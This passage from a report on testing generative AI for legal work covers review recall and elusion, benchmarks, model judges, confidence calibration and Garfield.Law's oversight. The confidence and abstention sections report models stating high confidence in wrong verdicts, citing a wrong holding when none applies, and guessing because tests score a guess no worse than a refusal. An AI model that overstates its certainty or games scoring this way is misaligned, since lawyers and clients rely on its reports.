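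Keeling's *Results Are In* describes the second test, which used about 45,000 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. A document was relevant only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant. The table compares the product with a conventional review, in which 24 people used older software. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals from Cormack and Grossman.

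| | aiR for Review | Older software and 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
| Precision | 29% (23–35%) | 39% (30–48%) |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Cormack and Grossman argue that this comparison is unfair. In the conventional review, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a reviewer then agreed it was relevant. The product's selections counted without this second check. If reviewers made the final decision in both workflows, recall would be 64 percent for the older software and 59.5 percent for the product. If only the software's selections counted, recall would be 97.2 percent for the older software and 88 percent for the product, though the older software selected about three quarters of all the documents.

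Cormack and Grossman also equalled the product's results using a method that learned from 2,000 labelled documents. They developed that method themselves, and Keeling's account appeared on Relativity's blog, so both sides have an interest in the result. Generative AI seems to be about as accurate as good older methods on this task and to need far less human time than a conventional review.

Some vendors report better numbers. Syllo reported in March 2025 that its product averaged an estimated 97.8 percent recall and 79.7 percent precision over its last ten completed reviews. High recall alone doesn't show that a product is accurate, because a product can achieve it by marking too many documents as relevant. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-Document Responsiveness Test, Model Price Did Not Predict Accuracy* describes a vendor's test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 96.3 percent but marked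 58 documents as relevant when only 27 were.

### Estimating what a review has missed

Elusion is the share of relevant documents among those a review has discarded. Suppose a review of 100,000 documents marks 20,000 as relevant, with a precision of 80 percent. It has found 16,000 relevant documents. Lawyers then read a random sample of 1,000 of the 80,000 discarded documents and find 20 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 2 percent. That implies about 1,600 missed documents in total:

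*recall* = 16,000 / (16,000 + 1,600) = 90.9%

A sample of 1,000 could contain a few more or fewer relevant documents by chance, so the true elusion rate could plausibly be between 1.2 and 3.1 percent. That puts recall between about 87 and 94 percent.

A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. If a review discards 900,000 and 5 percent of those are relevant, it has missed 45,000 of the relevant documents, and its recall is only 55 percent.

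The sample also has to come from the whole collection, including documents that reviewers have already rejected. In the opioid study, the conventional team's quality check indicated that the team had found 100 percent of the relevant material, but the random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64 percent. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the check could not detect relevant documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. Those documents were also used to train the software, which learned to make the same mistake. Most of the loss came from the reviewers, who rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant.

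The lawyers who read the sample can also introduce errors. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that they may be biased if they know the review has already discarded every document in it.

Sampling the entire collection avoids both problems. In the 100,000-document example, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 176 relevant documents, of which the review would have found about 160. The estimate of recall would again be 91 percent, with a range of roughly 86 to 94 percent. This estimate would be almost as precise as the one from the elusion test for the same number of documents, and it would account for mistakes by people as well as software.

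### Why courts tolerate a missed document but not an invented case

The party in the example fails to hand over about 1,600 relevant documents and doesn't know which they are. To find them, its lawyers would have to read 80,000 documents, of which only one in 50 is relevant. The reviewers in the opioid study read about 30 to 40 documents an hour. At that pace, the work would take between 2,000 and 2,600 hours, or more than an hour for each missed document, and the lawyers would still overlook some. By contrast, a lawyer can usually detect an invented case with a quick database search.

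The lawyer's responsibility also differs, because handing over documents means vouching for a reasonable search, while filing a brief means vouching for its contents. New York's model rule expressly requires the filer to make sure the brief contains no invented cases. A brief that cites 19 real cases and one invented case therefore breaks the rule, even though 95 percent of its citations are real.

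A missed document can still do more harm than an invented case. Recall counts every relevant document equally, but one of the 1,600 might decide the lawsuit. The estimate shows only that the search was thorough overall, so a court may still order the party to search again if the other side can point to a specific gap.

### Three properties that make errors measurable

Document review is unusually easy to measure for three reasons. It covers a fixed set of documents, so the share of relevant documents found has a clear meaning. A lawyer can judge one document in a minute or two, so correct answers can be produced quickly. And the legal standard allows some misses, so a measured rate is direct evidence of whether the work was good enough. The table shows how far other kinds of work share these properties.

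| | Fixed set of documents | Affordable correct answers | Legal standard that allows a rate of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract extraction | Yes | Usually | No, though a client can agree to one |
| Research memos | No | No | No |
| Drafting | No | For some parts | No |

Contract extraction comes closest to being easy to test on a customer's own documents. A company knows which contracts it has, and a lawyer can quickly find the governing law in most of them, though a liability cap that four amendments have changed takes longer. No rule sets how many clauses a lawyer may miss. A client that only wants an overview of its suppliers can agree to accept some errors, but probably not an overlooked deadline in its most important contract.

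A research memo draws on the whole of the law, and nobody has a complete list of the authorities it should cite. An expert can write a gold answer, but each one took about four hours in Legal Research Bench. An error rate from past memos shows how well the product usually performs, but the client relies on one particular memo. In document review, the sample measures the search as a whole, which is also what the court judges.

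Drafting is harder to test because two very different drafts can both be good. Lawyers can easily check some parts, such as whether a redline follows the client's playbook or whether the names and dates match the file. But they can't use an answer key to score whether an argument is persuasive. Cameron notes that chronologies also lack a yes-or-no answer key. He cites Grossman's warning that a citation can show that the software looked at the right document, but not that it interpreted the document correctly.

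### How to test a generative product

A useful test begins with a narrow task. Grange's *How law firms can truly know if AI works* suggests "extracting payment terms from supplier contracts" instead of "contract review", which covers dozens of smaller tasks. Before testing, the firm should also decide what error rate it would accept, because a fair limit is harder to set once everyone has seen the results.

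The firm then takes a random sample of finished matters for each type of document or assignment, because lawyers choosing from memory might pick too many unusual ones. Documents the firm uses to improve its prompts should not count toward the final score, since the prompts may work better on them than on new documents.

Suppose a manufacturer tests a product on 150 questions about clean contracts and 150 about scanned ones. The product gets six of the first group wrong (4 percent) and 45 of the second (30 percent), or 17 percent overall. In practice, 60 percent of the manufacturer's questions concern scanned contracts, so it should expect an error rate of 19.6 percent. With samples of this size, the true rate for scanned contracts could plausibly be from 23 to 38 percent. Proving that serious errors are very rare would take many more cases.

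Lawyers should write the gold answers, and the rubrics for any memos, before they see the product's output. A second lawyer should answer part of the sample independently, because one lawyer's answers may be a poor standard. In the opioid study, the expert marked 73 documents in the sample as relevant and the reviewers marked 120, but only 47 documents were in both sets. That is an overlap of 32 percent of the 146 documents that at least one side marked. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 16 to 35 percent.

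When the lawyers disagree, they can discuss why and clarify the instructions. If both answers are reasonable, the firm should report the question separately instead of counting it as a product error.

A product's output can also reveal mistakes in the gold answers. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that lawyers first judge each document without knowing how the review classified it, then recheck the conflicts and record any changes. The second look has to be even-handed. The expert in the opioid study rechecked 151 documents that the product had marked as relevant but he had not. After reading the product's reasons, he changed ten of them to relevant. Counting those ten would raise the product's precision from 29 to 33 percent.

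But as Cameron points out, nobody tested whether reading the product's reasoning could also have led the expert to reject documents he had marked as relevant. No second expert judged whether the reasoning was right or merely persuasive. A firm can reduce this problem by rechecking some of the answers where the lawyer and the product matched, and by having someone who has not read the product's reasons decide the ones where they differed.

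The scoring should count omissions separately from false or unsupported statements. Suppose the gold answer for a memo has 20 required points, and the product's memo covers 17 of them. The memo makes 40 statements, two of which are false or lack support in the cited source. Its recall is 85 percent and its precision is 95 percent. A single score would not show whether the lawyer who reviews such memos should spend more time looking for missing points or checking the statements in the memo. Lawyers should also record how serious each error is.

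Grange also recommends changing the questions. A spelling mistake or a synonym should not change the answer, but a different jurisdiction often should. The firm can also leave out a document the product needs, to see whether the product reports that the document is missing or answers anyway.

The firm should report results separately for each type of document. For the client in the subpoena study, an average would have hidden that the product worked well on emails but poorly on workpapers. The firm should also report the details needed to interpret the results, which Williams says include the jurisdiction, the size of the input and the version of the tool.

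### Repeating the test

A test result applies to one version of the product, with one set of instructions and one kind of document. Ahmadia and colleagues advise testing again if the prompt, the model or the documents change substantially. If the firm keeps its test documents and gold answers, the second test costs much less than the first.

The firm should then compare the two versions answer by answer. Suppose the new version corrects 15 of the old version's errors on a 300-question test but makes nine new ones. It makes only six fewer errors overall, and two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 30 percent of the time. The firm therefore has little evidence that the new version is better overall. The nine new errors are still worth examining, especially if most of them concern the same clause.

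If the firm keeps adjusting its prompts to fix errors on the same 300 questions, the score will improve more than the product's performance on new work. The firm can avoid this by adding some recent matters each time it runs the test and keeping a separate set of questions that nobody uses for adjustments.

### Keeping client documents confidential

Testing on real matters usually means giving client documents to a vendor. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) advises lawyers to check the vendor's terms first for whether it keeps the data or trains models on them, and to consider whether they need to notify the client. The duty of confidentiality continues after a matter closes. If another company's model grades the answers, the documents may go to that company too, and the firm also has to check its terms.

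Removing confidential details can make the test less realistic. Grange points out that identifying a contract's governing law can depend on clues such as a billing address. If the firm deletes the addresses, the product may fail a question it would normally get right.

Another option is to run the test on the firm's own computers. Williams calls for standard testing software that legal organisations could use on private data, because existing tools require technical expertise. Testing on the firm's computers would protect the documents only if the product could also run on the firm's systems or in an environment the client has approved.

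A firm can share its results without sharing the documents. The subpoena study reports how many decisions were right and wrong but does not name the client. More publications like this would help buyers.

### Checking a model judge

Grange advises against using a model judge without an expert's list of required points, because such judges can be inconsistent and biased. In an example from Thomson Reuters (2024), the gold answer was that a company could transfer a contract in a merger "with 30 days' prior written notice". The product's short answer mentioned only notice, although the rest of its response gave the 30 days. The judge treated the difference as minor. That seems reasonable, but a firm that copies only the short answers into a table for its client would need to count the omission as an error.

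Rechecking a sample of the judge's passes can change the result considerably. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 points, passing 920 and failing 80, for an apparent error rate of 8 percent. Lawyers recheck all 80 failures and find that 20 were correct, leaving 60 errors. They also recheck a random 100 of the passes and find five errors, which implies about 46 errors among all 920. The corrected estimate is 60 + 46 = 106 errors, or 10.6 percent.

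Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the sample of passes. Five errors in 100 passes are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent, so the product's error rate could be from 7.5 to 16 percent. The firm would learn most by checking more passes. It should also repeat the check when the judge's model changes.

Public data can help a firm choose a model to grade answers before showing it any client documents. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons between pairs of answers, all made by practising attorneys and covering 30 real legal tasks. A firm could use them to test how closely a model's grades match the attorneys'. Comparisons can show which of two products lawyers prefer, but not how often either one is wrong.

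### Thomson Reuters' test of its own product

CoCoBench is Thomson Reuters' test for CoCounsel Legal, and it uses several of the methods described above on a much larger scale than most customers could manage. According to Alexander, attorneys wrote its hundreds of tasks and drafted and reviewed the gold answers. More than 100 legal experts contributed, and practitioners and engineers spent over 15,000 hours on it. A fixed core of tasks lets the company track the product over time.

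Software grades every run and checks whether the cited sources support the claims. It distinguishes among invented authorities, real authorities that do not support the claim, claims with no citation, passages that only partly support a claim, and claims whose real support lies in a different authority. Experienced attorneys then review the work for correctness, completeness, readability and fitness for professional use.

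In August 2026, Alexander reported an attorney review of 50 complex tasks. The tasks would take a lawyer an estimated six hours on average, and CoCounsel Legal finished each in less than eight minutes. The attorneys judged its answer stronger than the expert's gold answer on nearly 40 percent of the tasks.

This result is impressive because specialists wrote the gold answers. A former partner at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis wrote the antitrust task, for example. The result also means that a gold answer is not always the best answer, so a grader who only checks for matches could mark down a better response.

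But the figure measures how often the attorneys preferred CoCounsel's answer, not how often that answer was accurate. Alexander does not say how many of the answers on the other 60 percent or so of the tasks were equally good, slightly weaker or unusable. A preferred answer can also contain a serious mistake, if it covers more issues than the gold answer but misstates one. Alexander gives no separate rates for omissions and invented or unsupported claims, even though the benchmark is designed to detect them. With only 50 tasks, the true preference rate on similar work could plausibly be between 25 and 55 percent.

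The time comparison leaves out review. If a lawyer needed two hours to check an answer, the total would be a little over two hours instead of six. That is still a large saving, but much smaller than a drop from six hours to eight minutes.

Thomson Reuters also chose the tasks, wrote the gold answers and sells the product. Alexander says that evaluating systems on realistic work changes their rankings, but the article does not give scores for competing products. It also does not report whether the attorneys reviewing the answers knew which came from CoCounsel, or how often they agreed with one another. Both could affect how much weight the 40 percent figure deserves.

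Earlier results from Thomson Reuters show why a buyer should ask for separate figures for each task. In the company's *Legal AI Benchmarking* (2024), CoCounsel's pass rates ranged from 98.8 percent for extracting contract data to 90.6 percent for summarising. The product has changed a great deal since then, but at the time it failed nearly eight times as often at summarising as at extraction.

Even a flawless vendor test would use documents the vendor chose instead of the customer's own. A customer could run the product on a random sample of its finished matters and have its own lawyers apply the same four-part attorney review to the product's answers and the original lawyers' work. The reviewers would see the two sets of work unlabeled and in random order.

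## Deciding which work needs a lawyer

A customer that has tested a product on its own documents knows roughly how often the product makes mistakes, but still has to decide which new outputs a lawyer should read closely. If lawyers read everything with equal care, they spend most of their time on work that is already right. The customer can instead send them the outputs that are most likely to be wrong, or that would do the most harm if they were.

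### Confidence, calibration and declining to answer

Confidence is a number that estimates the chance that an output is right. A language model can state its confidence when asked. Software can also calculate it from the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text it produced, or from how often the model repeats an answer when asked again.

Calibration is how well a product's confidence matches its accuracy. If a product is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right, about 70 percent of those it gives with 70 percent confidence, and so on.

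Declining to answer means giving no answer because the product lacks the facts or the knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests this behavior and also counts a response that points out a problem with the question. Declining is separate from reporting confidence, since a product can report low confidence and answer anyway, or decline without reporting any confidence.

For choosing which answers to check, it matters more that a product gives its wrong answers lower confidence scores than its right ones than that the scores match its actual accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. A product that is right nine times in ten and always reports 90 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a lawyer find the wrong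 answers. If a product instead reported 99 percent for every right answer and 95 percent for every wrong one, it would be far too confident in its mistakes, but a lawyer could find them all by checking the answers marked 95.

### How much selective review can save

Suppose a product extracts 1,000 clauses and gets 100 wrong. A lawyer reviews the 200 with the lowest confidence scores and corrects every error among them.

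| | Confidence ranks errors well | Confidence carries no information |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 200 reviewed clauses | 70 | 20 |
| Errors left in the other 800 | 30 | 80 |
| Error rate in the other 800 | 3.75% | 10% |
| Error rate in all 1,000 after review | 3% | 8% |

With useful confidence scores, the lawyer removes 70 percent of the errors by reading 20 percent of the clauses. More than a third of the clauses the lawyer reads are wrong, which may also help the lawyer stay attentive, since attention fades when errors are rare.

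The error rate in the unreviewed clauses means little on its own, because a firm can make it very low by sending almost every clause to review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore recommends always reporting it with the share of items that skipped review.

*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for digitising land records in Bangladesh that decides how much human review each page needs. A small model reads the handwritten page and drafts the record. If the model gives every piece of every field a probability of at least 99 percent, and no automatic rule raises a warning, a person compares the draft with the scan and confirms it with one key. Otherwise, a person reviews every field.

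The model got 86.8 percent of pages fully right in a test on index pages from 15 villages it had not seen in training. The confidence rule sent 2,702 pages (52.8 percent) to the quick check, and all but 19 of them (99.3 percent) were fully right. The other faulty pages, about 660, went to full review. In a timing study, four operators worked about three times as fast with the system as when typing the same kind of page by hand, with no loss of accuracy.

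The result depended heavily on how the software calculated confidence. When Munim and colleagues used the lowest probability on the page, a randomly chosen correct page scored higher than a randomly chosen faulty one about 95 percent of the time. When they used the probability of the first piece of each field, that figure fell to 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance, because the misread digit often comes later in the field.

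*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a study of financial documents, sets the cutoff using a separate batch of documents, so that the error rate among accepted items stays below a limit the operator chooses. Munim and colleagues tried a similar approach with a target of 99 percent accuracy. The resulting cutoff of 96.5 percent let 70.2 percent of the test pages through to the quick check, but only 98.7 percent of those pages were right. On 10,000 pages, the lower cutoff would spare about 1,740 more pages from full review and let through about 54 more faulty ones.

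### How well confidence tracks accuracy in legal work

The evidence on confidence is less encouraging for legal questions, which are harder than reading digits. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested three consumer chatbots on 60 Indian contract disputes, asking for a verdict and a confidence rating out of ten in each. At a confidence of nine or more, ChatGPT gave four wrong verdicts, Perplexity gave nine and Meta AI gave 19. Meta AI's confidence averaged 9.1, and a lawyer who checked only the answers it rated below nine would have missed all 19 of those errors. The prompt told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have raised their confidence.

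Tests outside law suggest the problem is general. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This makes their confidence scores less useful for deciding which work needs a lawyer, since hard questions produce most of the errors. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the most accurate of 15 models was not the best calibrated, so a buyer cannot assume that a more accurate product also has more trustworthy confidence scores.

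Asking the same question repeatedly works better, but it misses errors that a model makes every time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked models whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. They put each question to a model twelve times in four slightly different formats. Claude Sonnet 5 gave twelve identical answers to 76 of 93 questions, and it was right on 70 of those and wrong on the other six.

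A lawyer who reviewed only the other 17 questions would have left six errors in place. A single set of Claude Sonnet 5's answers contained about 14 errors on average, so reviewing 18 percent of the questions would have caught a little under 60 percent of the errors. That is much better than choosing questions at random, but it takes twelve times as many calls to the model. Unanimous answers can still be wrong, because a model can misread a clause the same way every time. For the four models in this part of the study, unanimous answers were right between 80 and 92 percent of the time.

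### Whether models decline when they should

The October 2026 study *Commit or Abstain?* tested whether models decline to cite a case when none of the available cases fits. Each question showed a passage from a US court opinion with the description of a cited case's holding removed. The model had to pick the right holding from five candidates or answer that none applied. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the researcher replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

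When none of the candidate holdings was right, the six ordinary language models picked one anyway between 38 and 86 percent of the time. These were mostly cheaper models running with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models may do better. The study also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong holding 30 percent of the time, but it also declined to answer 26 percent of the questions that had a right answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ordinary models, declined 4 percent of those questions.

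Whether Jev's extra caution is worthwhile depends on how often the right authority is missing. In the test, it was missing from 31 percent of the questions. If it were missing from only 50 of a firm's 1,000 questions, then at the measured rates Jev would pick a wrong holding for about 15 of them and Gemini for about 19. But Jev would also needlessly decline about 250 of the other 950, compared with about 40 for Gemini. The firm would do roughly 210 extra lookups to avoid four wrong citations.

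Combining two models gave a better trade-off. Gemini alone cited a wrong holding on 18.4 percent of the questions. Accepting its answer only when a decision model agreed cut that figure to 9.4 percent, but raised the share of questions sent to a person needlessly from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. That is about one unnecessary lookup for each wrong citation avoided, which most lawyers would probably accept.

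Models guess partly because most tests score a wrong answer and a refusal the same, so guessing can only raise their scores. Training a model to reason at length may not reduce guessing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites 2025 research that found such training made models, on average, 24 percent worse at declining to answer.

Developers also train products with scoring models that rate possible answers, and these may not reward a justified refusal. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested scoring models on pairs of answers about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. In some pairs, the supporting passage was missing and the better answer was a refusal. One small model rated the better answer higher in 61.8 percent of all pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Extra training improved scores by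 up to 25.6 points, so it can at least partly fix this weakness.

### Review by type of risk

Confidence indicates how likely an error is, but not how much harm it would do. When that harm is taken into account, a lawyer may need to check a lease renewal date before an old contract's label, even if the product is far more likely to have got the date right.

Some work therefore needs a lawyer's review regardless of the AI's confidence score. Citations in court filings are the clearest example. *Commit or Abstain?* points to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeals court decision, for the principle that lawyers must read and verify every authority they cite. A lawyer can use confidence scores to decide which cases to read first, but not which ones to skip.

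Contract teams can set similar rules for each kind of clause. *Contract2Plan* (2026) proposes a system for purchasing departments in which software applies clear routine terms, such as minimum order sizes and delivery times, but sends ambiguous penalty clauses with exceptions to a person. Test results can help a firm decide which clauses need a lawyer. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) had four models extract clauses from 510 contracts. Of the clauses the models found, 65 to 74 percent of those on amounts and obligations had content errors, compared with 29 to 35 percent of those on dates. A single model judged the results, and the marking was so strict that losing one exception could make a clause wrong. But all four models did worst on amounts and obligations.

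Firms also need fixed rules for omissions. Software can attach a confidence score to the answer "no such clause", but a case missing from a memo has no score. A firm could, for example, require a second search for every memo on whether a claim is out of time, even when the memo's contents have high confidence scores.

### Narrowing the task at Garfield

A firm can also keep the riskiest work away from the software, as the law firm Garfield.Law does. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield as the first firm in England and Wales to provide legal services purely through AI. It recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

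Garfield AI's founder, the litigator Philip Young, explained how it works in The Geek in Review's *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (2025). The customer uploads an invoice and any written contract. Garfield extracts the facts and rejects the claim if it is too large, too old or covered by an arbitration clause. Otherwise, it drafts a demand letter and, if the debtor doesn't pay, the court documents for each later stage.

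The SRA's statement describes several controls. Garfield cannot propose case law, which the SRA calls a "high-risk area" for language models. Clients must approve every step, named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and claims get closer oversight in the launch phase. According to the UK government's *AI Growth Lab case studies*, the SRA also agreed arrangements for monitoring the firm.

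Excluding case law should prevent the invented citations that have embarrassed many other lawyers, without anyone having to check for them. But it also makes Garfield less useful when a dispute depends on precedent, and Garfield can still misread an invoice or a deadline. The client's approval is only a partial safeguard, because a plumber can confirm that a customer owes him £2,000 but probably can't tell whether the claim form is legally sound.

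By mid-2026, clients had started more than 600 claims through Garfield, which had recovered or resolved over £500,000, according to its own figures in Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. It had won its first trial, a dispute over £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield prepared the claim, four witness statements and the trial bundle, and a human barrister argued the case. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that the judge awarded the full sum and dismissed a counterclaim. These figures don't measure how often Garfield makes errors, and one win is little evidence of the quality of its other claims.

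### Moving from full review to sampling

At launch, Young read every document Garfield generated. He told Legal Futures that he would move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*). A later article, *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, reported that he was still the solicitor who checked each document before it went out. There seems to be no public report that the firm has since switched to sampling.

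Having a solicitor check every document is hard to sustain at low prices and high volumes. Garfield charges £7.50 for a formal letter demanding payment, so if a solicitor's time costs £150 an hour, three minutes of checking uses up the whole fee. One person can probably check 600 claims in a little over a year, or about 11 a week, but not many times that number.

A clean record during full review does not rule out serious errors later. If a firm has checked 600 documents and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5 percent, or 50 in the next 10,000. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a system for reviewing company filings that handled 258 of 310 test filings without review and got about five wrong, an error rate of 1.94 percent. But five errors in 258 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.5 percent, and the results did not pass the paper's own strict statistical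 test for certifying the system as ready to use.

Sampling catches common errors but usually misses rare ones. Suppose a firm sends out 10,000 documents a year, and five of them contain a disastrous mistake, such as suing the wrong company. A lawyer who reads a random 5 percent has a 77 percent chance of seeing none of the five. Even if one turns up, the lawyer learns only that such mistakes happen, and the others have already gone out.

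Full review may still not be worth its cost. If each check costs £10 and catches 80 percent of errors, the firm pays £100,000 to catch four mistakes, or £25,000 per mistake. That is hard to justify when the most a client can claim is £10,000, but it would be cheap for a firm handling large acquisitions. Garfield's limit on the size of claims therefore makes sampling easier to defend, although it does not limit the harm to someone the firm wrongly sues.

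The firm could find more of the disasters with the same 500 checks by choosing which documents to check. If four of the five disasters occur in 500 claims that the debtor disputes, a lawyer who reads all of those claims will see all four, whereas the random sample would include an average of one every four years. This works only if the firm knows where the dangerous errors are. The firm also needs to check a small random sample of everything else, including outputs with high confidence, to find the kinds of error it did not expect.

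Earlier results may not hold for new kinds of work. In five of the 15 villages that Munim and colleagues tested, fewer than 99 percent of the quick-checked pages were right. They recommend starting each new village with a stricter cutoff and auditing its quick-checked pages. A law firm could do the same when it takes on a new client or an unfamiliar form of contract.
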